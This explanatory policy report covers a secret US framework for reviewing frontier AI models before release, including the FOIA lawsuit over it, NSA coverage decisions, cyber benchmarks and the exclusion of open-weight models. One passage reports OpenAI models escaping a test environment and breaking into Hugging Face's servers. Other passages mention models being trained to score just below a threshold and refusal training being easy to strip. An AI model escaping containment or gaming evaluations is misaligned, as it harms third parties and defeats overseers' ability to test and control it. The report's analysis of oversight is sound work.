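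The order requires the framework to include confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, but these cover how the government handles a developer's model. They are no reason to hide the terms themselves, because a company can keep its model secret under a contract whose standard form is public.

### The reasons for secrecy

The White House has said little on the record about why the framework is not public. It declined to comment to Axios and did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons. Mitchell reported two defences of the decision, without attributing either to a named official: national security, and that the document was still evolving.

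National security is a good reason to hide the tests. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker could learn which techniques the government considers most dangerous. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticized the framework's secrecy but agreed that officials should withhold anything that could help someone mount an AI-powered attack. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) argued for targeted restrictions, since definitions such as "covered model" and "state of the art" are relatively safe to release. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute likewise told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works".

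The security argument justifies withholding the whole framework only if the text contains sensitive material throughout. Such material might include how the government stores models or what it looks for in them. The administration has not publicly made that case in any detail. It also showed the document to staff from at least six companies, and no account of the meeting mentions security clearances.

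The second defence is weaker because agencies often publish rules that they expect to change. CISA's public directive of June 10 replaced two older ones, and few people would argue that CISA should have kept the older ones secret until it had settled on a final version. Keeping the text unpublished lets officials correct mistakes quickly and without a public argument, but a company may not know which version applies to it. According to Mitchell's sources, some people at the August 4 meeting already felt that officials had given little guidance on how the framework would work, while others attributed this to its evolving nature.

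### Objections from outside the room

According to Semafor, people in the industry worried that companies not briefed by officials might not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. If so, the secrecy would undermine the framework's purpose. Theresa Payton, chief information officer in the George W. Bush White House, told the Daily Signal that nobody had a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box".

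This may affect few companies at first. Sources told Axios that many firms with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework anyway (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). A developer that is unsure can ask the government. But Axios reports that the details are available only to companies in the process, so a newcomer may have to approach the government before it can read the terms. A firm about a year behind the leaders faces the hardest decision, since it must plan its security and release schedule without knowing what joining would involve.

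Others object that outsiders cannot check the review. Londoño reasoned that an evaluation is meant to give a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, and that a second opinion reassures people only if they know who gave it and how. Otherwise, an approval or a refusal might reflect political favour or an incompetent tester. Londoño also asked whether a company would still be liable for harm if its safety assessment contained a false claim but the government had approved the model.

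Publishing the framework would answer only part of this objection. Outsiders could see who conducts a review and how, but they would still need some account of the results to judge whether a particular review was sound. The order does not require the government to publish results either.

Even so, knowing the procedure would be useful, as the reporting on safety incidents shows. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 9, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. Outsiders learned of this gap five weeks after the companies had read the text, and only because someone remembered it. By then OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report on the breach, and two independent groups,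 METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis. In a lawsuit over the framework, Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts these reports with the government's silence and argues that researchers now designing safeguards cannot tell whether federal reviewers test for the same failure.

A third group of critics thinks that secrecy helps the largest companies. Smaller and open-source labs told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". The biggest developers also commented on the draft and can plan around terms that their competitors haven't read. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor's reporting that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from the preview. Forlini's sources said that some smaller companies attended the meeting, but nobody has identified those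 companies.

But the framework also burdens the leading companies, which are the most likely to have covered models and so would bear the delay and the security requirements. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, said that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. Citizen Digital's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* quotes him as saying that the country still lacks a predictable process set out in statute. The incumbents' advantage therefore lies mainly in information. Whether it outweighs the burden of the review depends on terms that outsiders can't see, and publishing them would remove much of the advantage but not the burden.

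Critics of the decision to keep the framework secret disagree about regulation itself. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants stricter federal rules and objected that a rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. In the group's statement, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Rocco wrote that the decision deepened a serious gap in federal oversight. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling", and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it disappointing.

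Allied governments also lack information about the framework. When Axios asked whether foreign governments might count as trusted partners, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the industry's question from May about sharing models with allies was still unresolved on October 13.

### Letters and requests for the text

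In early September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, as first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, led the letter. According to Stan, the coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the largest labs while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says. On October 6, Democrats were still pressing the administration for answers, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

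Other critics turned to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses. Sam Hammond, AI policy director at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, had filed a request by August 5. Hammond told the Daily Signal that the National Cyber Director's office and the implementing agencies "do not have executive privilege" and that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records".

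The claim about executive privilege is too broad. FOIA's Exemption 5 covers privileged communications within the government, and agencies regularly use it to withhold deliberations that come before a decision. Hammond's argument about final decisions is stronger, because courts generally do not let agencies use the protection for deliberations to hide a policy they have adopted and are applying. Showing the text to private companies also makes it harder to describe as an internal communication. No outcome of Hammond's request is publicly known.

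### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent its own requests on August 7 to the National Cyber Director's office, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. The group asked for the text of the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement. It also asked for similar records on Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse. It did not seek the classified benchmark or threshold.

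Only the National Cyber Director's office gave a substantive reply within the ten days allowed for a decision on faster handling. It said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). On September 1, the group sued all four bodies in the federal district court in Washington and asked for an injunction requiring them to respond by September 30. It argued that the records would lose their value if they arrived late, because new models were already going through the review and California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

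Protect Democracy's public statements go further than its legal filings. Its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), says the review has no "legal authority of any kind". In its complaint, the group claims only that the government has not specified a statutory basis. A voluntary programme needs less authority than a compulsory one, and the Commerce Department had been testing models by agreement since 2024. The stronger claim would need evidence that the government uses the framework to compel companies.

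The science office released the first records within two weeks of the lawsuit, but the 132 pages were almost entirely redacted. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, they showed little more than that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. On September 15, the parties filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request. It still sought the framework's text and now asked for the documents identifying the trusted partners.

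On Friday, October 30, the National Cyber Director's office replied on behalf of all four defendants that it had found 30 relevant records (60 pages) and would release none. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement reached in September. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, had said in mid-September that she expected to agree on a schedule for producing records. Such agreements normally set response dates but leave the government free to claim exemptions, so the refusal did not necessarily breach this one.

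The government had to supply an index describing each record and the reason for withholding it. The index lists a seven-page draft of the executive order, dated May 24, three days after Trump called off the first signing, with a discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal authorities. Government lawyers evidently considered whether the order had a legal basis, but their conclusions remain secret.

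The government cited three exemptions for the framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny. Exemption 1 covers information that is properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret. Exemption 5 covers privileged communications. The government did not cite Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so it does not seem to be arguing that the text would expose the companies' secrets.

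Citing Exemption 1 conflicts with the most natural reading of the White House official's remark in August. A largely unclassified document can contain a classified passage, such as one that reveals the threshold, but FOIA requires an agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The letter said that nothing could be separated. Officials may have classified the text after the August meeting, or the official who spoke to Axios may have been careless. Judges usually defer to the executive branch about what would endanger national security, so Exemption 1 is likely to be a greater obstacle for Protect Democracy than Exemption 5. The group's best reply is that officials had already shown the document to Meta, Nvidia and other companies.

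As of early December 2026, the administration had not published the framework or announced a revised version. No full copy was known to have leaked, and no court was known to have ruled on the exemptions.

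## How a model is judged to be covered, and why open-weight models are left out

The framework is unpublished, so outsiders have only two descriptions of a covered frontier model, and they differ. Section 3 of the order bases coverage on hacking ability alone and does not distinguish between open and closed models. People who attended the August 4 meeting described a definition that is limited to closed models but includes national security risks in general. Unlike the published order, their account comes from memory and reached the public through unnamed sources.

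### From the developer's question to the NSA's answer

Under section 3, a developer may ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. Officials measure the model's "advanced cyber capabilities" on the classified benchmark and compare the result with the threshold. The NSA Director decides after consulting the officials named in the order. Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to see its own model's score. If the model is covered, the developer may then offer the government access to it for up to 30 days.

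The order is less clear about who decides whether a model is covered than this sequence suggests. In the Federal Register text, the sentence that assigns "such a determination" to the NSA Director directly follows a passage about determining the threshold. The clause on individual models has developers approach "the Federal Government" and names no official. On a strict reading, the Director sets the threshold, but someone else could decide on each model under the framework.

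Most commentators assume that the Director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, and some object. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this arrangement leaves nobody outside to catch mistakes. Liu proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that adding another assessor would take more time and resources.

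The threshold is classified, and the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", so a company can't tell from public documents whether its model is likely to qualify. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects a definition to emerge inside the classified process instead of through public rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft and takes comments. Publishing a threshold does not have to reveal the test behind it. OpenAI, for example, publicly describes the risk levels it applies to its own models without releasing all of its test questions.

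There is also no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. The 30-day limit applies to models already covered, and officials need some access to a model to measure it before they can decide. A developer could therefore wait weeks for an answer and then spend up to 30 more days in the access window. The framework may count both periods together, but no published account says so.

A developer that disagrees with the result cannot appeal. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, and the label by itself imposes no legal duty that a judge could review. The company can decline to go further, but that is an adequate remedy only if declining has no other drawbacks. If officials make the opposite mistake and clear a dangerous model, neither the company nor the public has a procedure for finding out.

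One reason to withhold scores is that a developer given detailed results for each new version could gradually work out the threshold and train a model to score just below it. But a company told only "covered" or "not covered" gets little help in making its model safer.

Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objected that the label itself isn't voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted his complaint that the NSA decides through a benchmark "you can't see or contest", and that a developer can refuse only the next step, handing over access. He is right about section 3(a), which does not require the NSA to wait for a request. In practice, though, the agency normally needs the developer's cooperation to measure an unreleased model. It can measure a released model without help, but by then the access window has passed.

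The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). With that access, the agency could identify covered models itself instead of relying on developers to come forward.

### What a cyber benchmark measures

The benchmark's contents are classified, but public tests show what such a benchmark can measure. The simplest use short, self-contained puzzles, like the hidden-text tasks that the British testers gave Mythos Preview. A computer can check the answers, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

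Cybench is a widely used set of these puzzles. Two days after Trump signed the order, Chris Meserole, who directs an association of six large AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every Cybench task (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). He also said that many public cyber benchmarks were close to being unable to measure further improvement.

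Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own set of 96 short tasks, covering skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), web attacks and cryptography. It grades them by how much experience a person would need. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest usually require ten years or more in the field.

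AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, which lets it calculate a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI calculated that the 80% time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the time horizon would grow almost sixfold in a year. Three months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months.

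The tasks then became too easy for a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

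ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, which is one stage of an attack. It gives the model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets. The model may only crash the program, or it may reach arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any commands on the target. The benchmark therefore distinguishes between models that would all fail a pass-or-fail test.

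Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. AISI's first well-known range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts in April. The newer version completed it in six of ten, and also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate path for the attacker to find, and it followed many of the practices that security specialists recommend. On December 1, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to completion. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest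 cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same performance. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the range also had no security team watching for intruders and that a configuration error gave the model a head start. These are good reasons not to infer that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into any well-run company. But turning off the safeguards is the right way to test whether a model is covered, as it is in CAISI's evaluations.

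| Test | What the model has to do | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve short hacking puzzles | Mythos Preview: every task |
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known browser flaws into working exploits | Leading US models: 76.2% on average |
| The Last Ones | Take over a weakly defended network | Best two models: 7 and 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Complete a second simulated attack | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts |
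| Zero Energy | Take over a network with stronger security | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 attempts |

### Why a fixed threshold ages quickly

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most AI benchmarks, not only cyber ones, reach their ceiling within years or even months of their introduction. Once several models solve every task, the test can't show which is the most dangerous.

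One remedy is to combine many tests on a single scale. Ho and colleagues estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so they can compare models that were never given the same test. CAISI uses a related method to measure hacking ability. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so if the weaker model has a 50% chance of success, the stronger one has about a 91% chance. If officials set the threshold as a point on such a scale, they could retire easy tasks and add hard ones without moving it.

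But even with a perfect scale, a fixed threshold would cover more and more models as the field improved. Suppose the NSA had defined a covered model as one that could complete The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts. In early April, only Mythos Preview would have qualified. By August, at least four closed models already on general release had done it, and so had Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The government would have had to examine many models no more dangerous than those anyone could already use.

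If officials raise the threshold to keep the number of reviews manageable, some models that would have alarmed them a few months earlier will go unreviewed. That can be sensible, because a new model adds little danger if equally capable ones are already available. But it changes the purpose of the threshold from identifying models that can do serious harm to identifying models that can do more harm than existing ones. The order doesn't specify which purpose the agencies should adopt.

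The order tells the agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmark, so they can update it, but it sets no timetable. Meserole argued in testimony that the latest models followed a trend that had been visible for nearly two years. This suggests that officials could roughly predict progress and schedule revisions instead of waiting until a model reaches the test's limit. But after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded its earlier trends, AISI said it couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth.

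A model's score also depends on how officials test it. AISI found that results improved when a model could use more tokens, and that two versions of Mythos Preview performed quite differently on the same range. If an agency tests an early version with a small token budget, the model could score below the threshold even though the finished version would easily exceed it. The order does not provide for retesting a model after its developer changes it.

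### Training compute as an alternative threshold

Biden's Executive Order 14110 used a threshold that developers could check themselves. Companies had to report on models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers can estimate this number, called training compute, before training starts from how many chips they plan to use and how long they plan to run them. Nobody has to test the finished model, and the threshold can be public because knowing it doesn't help anyone prepare a model for a test.

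Training compute is only an indirect measure of danger, however. The paper *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using it as a first filter for models that might be risky. Regulators would then require developers to notify them and would test the models' abilities before deciding on any restrictions. Order 14409 tests capabilities but has no compute filter, so finding risky models depends on which developers come forward.

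Fixed compute thresholds become outdated because more models exceed them as chips improve and companies spend more. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to raise their thresholds over time or cope with a large number of models.

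Better training methods let developers produce stronger models with the same amount of compute or less. In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on X that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. The post's anonymous author thought this was very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute.

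Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases would fall below Biden's threshold if it were still in force, but it might still have caught the models that caused the most concern. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, noted that "most" allows for exceptions and guessed that the Mythos and Fable models had used more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic has not published a figure for each model. Anthropic's disclosure still shows that a developer can reach the frontier below the old threshold, so a government that used compute alone would miss some of the models it wanted to see.

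At almost the same time, Anthropic's chief science officer discussed another possible measure, pretraining loss, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it as one basis for common limits on development. It has a serious weakness for judging hacking ability, because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by practising tasks such as writing code. For example, Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, and the new model scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3 on a hacking test.

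A capability threshold is therefore the better basis for a review of hacking risk, even though it is harder to administer. The best argument for also keeping a compute threshold is that a company can tell from its own records when to contact the government, whereas under Order 14409 it has to ask whether its model is covered.

### The definition reported in August

The framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, according to several unnamed sources cited in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*.

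The framework's phrase "national security risks" is broader than the order because it could include help with making biological weapons, whereas the classified benchmark measures only hacking. The phrase may refer only to hacking that threatens national security, or it may be meant to leave room to examine other dangers. Companies can agree to wider tests in a voluntary arrangement, as several had already done with CAISI.

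In other respects the reported definition is narrower. It would exclude any open-weight model, however well it could hack, and any dangerous closed model that was not state of the art. Because "state of the art" is relative, the threshold rises as models improve, without anyone having to revise a number. But if a developer keeps the most capable model for internal use, the second best may be the most dangerous one that outsiders can use, and a strict comparison with the best model in existence could exclude it.

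It isn't clear how this definition works with the classified threshold. It may only describe the companies that should come forward, with the NSA deciding each case by measurement, or it may add conditions that a model must meet in addition to passing the threshold. The order does not mention any such conditions.

Axios' sources complained that neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk" had a clear definition. A month later, sources told Axios that the definition of covered models was still undecided. One described the government's approach as telling industry "you know what I mean". This works well enough for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which know when they are about to release one of the strongest models, but it is much less useful to a company whose new model is nearly as good as the best of the previous generation.

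### Why the framework leaves out open-weight models

The order covers "AI models" of every kind, so officials introduced the exclusion of open-weight models when they wrote the framework. According to Axios, the framework's definition covers only closed-source models, and a separate provision states that nothing in the framework should be interpreted as restricting open models once they have been released. The second provision alone would still have allowed a review before release, but the definition rules it out. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as applying to models made by American companies, a limit that Axios did not mention.

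No official has publicly explained in detail why open-weight models are excluded. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross gave the fullest statement of the administration's attitude toward them at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, on the day officials briefed the companies. He called open source a "vital" part of American AI and said the government wanted American open models to be competitive and preferred worldwide. Open models give start-ups and developers access to technology they might not otherwise have.

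Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* links these remarks to the administration's wider case for open models. Such models can lower costs and help academic researchers, and an organisation can run one on its own computers without sending sensitive data to a supplier. The White House's AI Action Plan also argued that widely used American models could become global standards. On this view, slowing them down would leave more of the market to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

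Cairncross also said that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials had finished it and called for a flexible structure. That argument applies to rigid rules for any fast-moving technology, so it doesn't explain why a voluntary review should cover closed models and leave out open ones. Promoting open models is a better reason, though it would be stronger if officials had shown that a review of up to 30 days would seriously harm the adoption of those models.

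A simpler explanation for the exclusion of Chinese models is that their developers would have little reason to give an American intelligence agency an unreleased model, and the order provides no way to make them do so. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces" and that "China doesn't care about that." Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen models.

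The government has other ways to deal with Chinese models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, officials in 2025 considered an order that would have let American companies host the models only if the companies guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department considered putting developers on the Entity List, which restricts dealings with named foreign organisations. The NSA and the National Cyber Director's office discussed an advisory against using the models. All of these measures address use in the United States and would not prevent hackers elsewhere from downloading the models.

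Chinese companies are expected to refuse, but that doesn't explain why the framework also leaves out American open models, whose developers might well cooperate. Review before release could also matter most for open models. A closed developer can watch for misuse, ban customers, strengthen its safeguards and withdraw a model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that an open developer permanently loses those options once it publishes the weights. Anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it in private.

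The best defence of the exclusion is that releasing another open-weight model may add no risk. If a Chinese company has already published a model that is equally good at hacking, delaying an American one by a month sets its developer back and protects nobody. This defence is convincing for an American open model that trails the Chinese ones, but not for one that would be better at hacking than any other open model, because its release would give attackers capabilities they didn't have before.

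### How well recent open models can hack

When officials finished the framework at the end of July, open models were well behind the best closed ones. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, a few days before Moonshot was due to release its weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They tested the model before anyone could download it, so the government can sometimes measure an open model early without a framework, though it can't delay the release.

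Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution in any of the benchmark's 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

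Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so only three months earlier. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks during the tests.

AISI measured the lag more systematically with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking before Kimi K3. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On simulated networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months before it. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also warned that the estimate couldn't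 be used to predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

If the lag of four to seven months held, open models would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. To limit misuse, the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%. These figures, from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), suggest that a developer can more than double a model's hacking score in three months even while limiting its hacking ability.

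Kimi K3.1 Pro was also close to the best closed models in general programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. GPT-6 Astra is one of the two models that broke into Zero Energy, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's higher score doesn't show that it could do the same. Finding and exploiting flaws in an unfamiliar network requires skills that an ordinary programming test may not measure.

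Removing hazardous training data should last longer than teaching a model to refuse requests, because people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, according to AISI. But somebody with suitable data and enough computing power can still undo the removal by training the model further, and Moonshot's higher score shows roughly what this model could then do.

No outsider can say whether Kimi K3.1 Pro would pass the NSA's threshold, but the model probably comes close if the threshold is near the level that Mythos Preview reached in April. Excluding open-weight models became harder to defend in November, when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights. In August, the best open model seldom completed a test that closed models often passed. GPT-6 Astra came out by early September, so if open models continue to trail closed ones by the same interval, an open model of similar ability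 would be available between January and April 2027.

### Who gains from the exclusion

Some experts think the exclusion gives open developers, especially Chinese ones, an advantage over closed American companies. A closed developer that joins the framework may have to wait up to 30 days and meet the government's security terms, while an open developer can publish at once. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the exclusion could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost", which the administration probably did not want. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted that many of the best open models are Chinese. He thought the administration seemed more afraid of an oligopoly of closed AI companies than of Chinese competition.

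Smaller and open-source labs expect the opposite effect, because customers may prefer closed models that seem government-approved. A bank or hospital might value that apparent approval more than getting a new model a month earlier. An excluded open developer with few security specialists also misses a free expert assessment before publication, the only time it could still decide not to publish.

Both effects are possible, but no published evidence measures either. The delay is probably the smaller effect. Open models were four to seven months behind in AISI's hacking tests, so a wait of up to 30 days would reduce a closed developer's lead without removing it. Any benefit from apparent approval depends on customers knowing which models the government has reviewed, and the government has not published a list.

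Officials told companies on August 4 that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's sources. To do so, they would have to drop "closed-source" from the definition and decide what should happen if a review found a model too dangerous to publish. The developer of a closed model can release it to trusted partners first and add safeguards before a wider launch. The developer of an open model could also give partners early access, but publishing the weights afterwards would still make the same abilities available to everyone. Because the order rules out compulsory licensing, the developer would make the final decision on whether to publish.

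## What a developer hands over and who receives the model next

Section 3(b) of the order sets when the government gets access to a covered model, but leaves the security terms and the choice of partners to the framework. Outsiders know those terms only from unnamed sources.

### When the government's 30 days fall

According to the Federal Register text, the government may have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner, and the first to get access.

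Many news reports count the 30 days back from a different date than the order does. WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* describes vetting for up to 30 days before public release. Fortune (2026) also refers to public release, but treats the 30 days as the time developers have to submit a model. Rosen and O’Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, follow the order's wording in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*.

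If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on October 1 and to the public on November 1, government access under the order could begin on September 1, 61 days before public release. If the 30 days were counted back from public release instead, government access could begin no earlier than October 2, a day after the partners got the model. Under the abandoned 90-day draft, it could have begun on July 3.

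| Event | Order's wording | Common press version |
|---|---|---|
| Government access can begin | September 1 | October 2 |
| Partners receive the model | October 1 | October 1 |
| Public release | November 1 | November 1 |

In the press version, officials would first see the model after it had left the company, too late to influence who received it. The two versions give the same date only if a developer skips the partner stage and releases the model to everyone at once. The order doesn't require that stage or set its length.

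The 30 days depend on a planned date, and the order doesn't specify what happens if that date changes. If the developer in the example found a fault in September and moved the partners' date to October 15, the government's access might end after 30 days, continue until the new date or start again. De Mooy (2026), an AI governance consultant, made a similar complaint in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* after the government's review of GPT-5.6 in June. De Mooy wrote that nobody had defined when the clock starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when time runs out.

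The August descriptions of the framework use the looser wording. Sources told Axios about a "30-day pre-release government review period", and Nolan wrote that developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. Neither account says that the period ends when trusted partners receive the model. It is more likely that reporters shortened the phrase, since the order told the agencies to build a framework around that date, but officials could have changed the end point when they wrote the document.

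### Access to a model and the protections around it

A developer can give officials access to a model by letting them send requests to it on the developer's own computers, or by giving them a copy of the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. With a copy, testers can work on a classified network without the company seeing their questions. But anyone who steals the copy has the whole model, including its hacking capabilities.

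The order doesn't specify which kind it means. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads it as giving the government a pre-release copy. Axios' sources said models would be stored in high-security environments, which also suggests a copy, though a developer could provide such an environment itself.

Testers also benefit from knowing how the company trained the model, what safeguards it has and what the company's own tests found, because they can then look for blind spots and check the company's claims. Any document with this information could also reveal trade secrets. The order mentions only access to models, so whether developers share documents would depend on the framework or a separate agreement.

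The order makes access subject to "appropriate" protections. Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms limit what officials may reveal about the model. Cybersecurity terms protect it from outside hackers. Insider-risk terms guard against authorised users who might copy or leak what they find. Intellectual-property terms protect the developer's ownership of the model and its methods. The order also allows for limits on how the government uses the model.

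Limits on how the government uses the model could be the hardest terms to agree on. A model that finds unknown flaws can help an agency repair its own networks or break into someone else's, and the NSA's work includes both. Theo Bearman, an IAPS researcher quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, wants the government to use the model for defence during the access window as well as testing it. That would partly answer John Thickstun's question about what the government would do with the extra month. None of the terms reported in August covers use, so it's unclear whether the framework allows defensive use.

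Axios' sources described security terms that include secure storage and detailed logs of who accesses a model. Logs help investigators trace a theft and may deter an employee from attempting one, though they don't block it.

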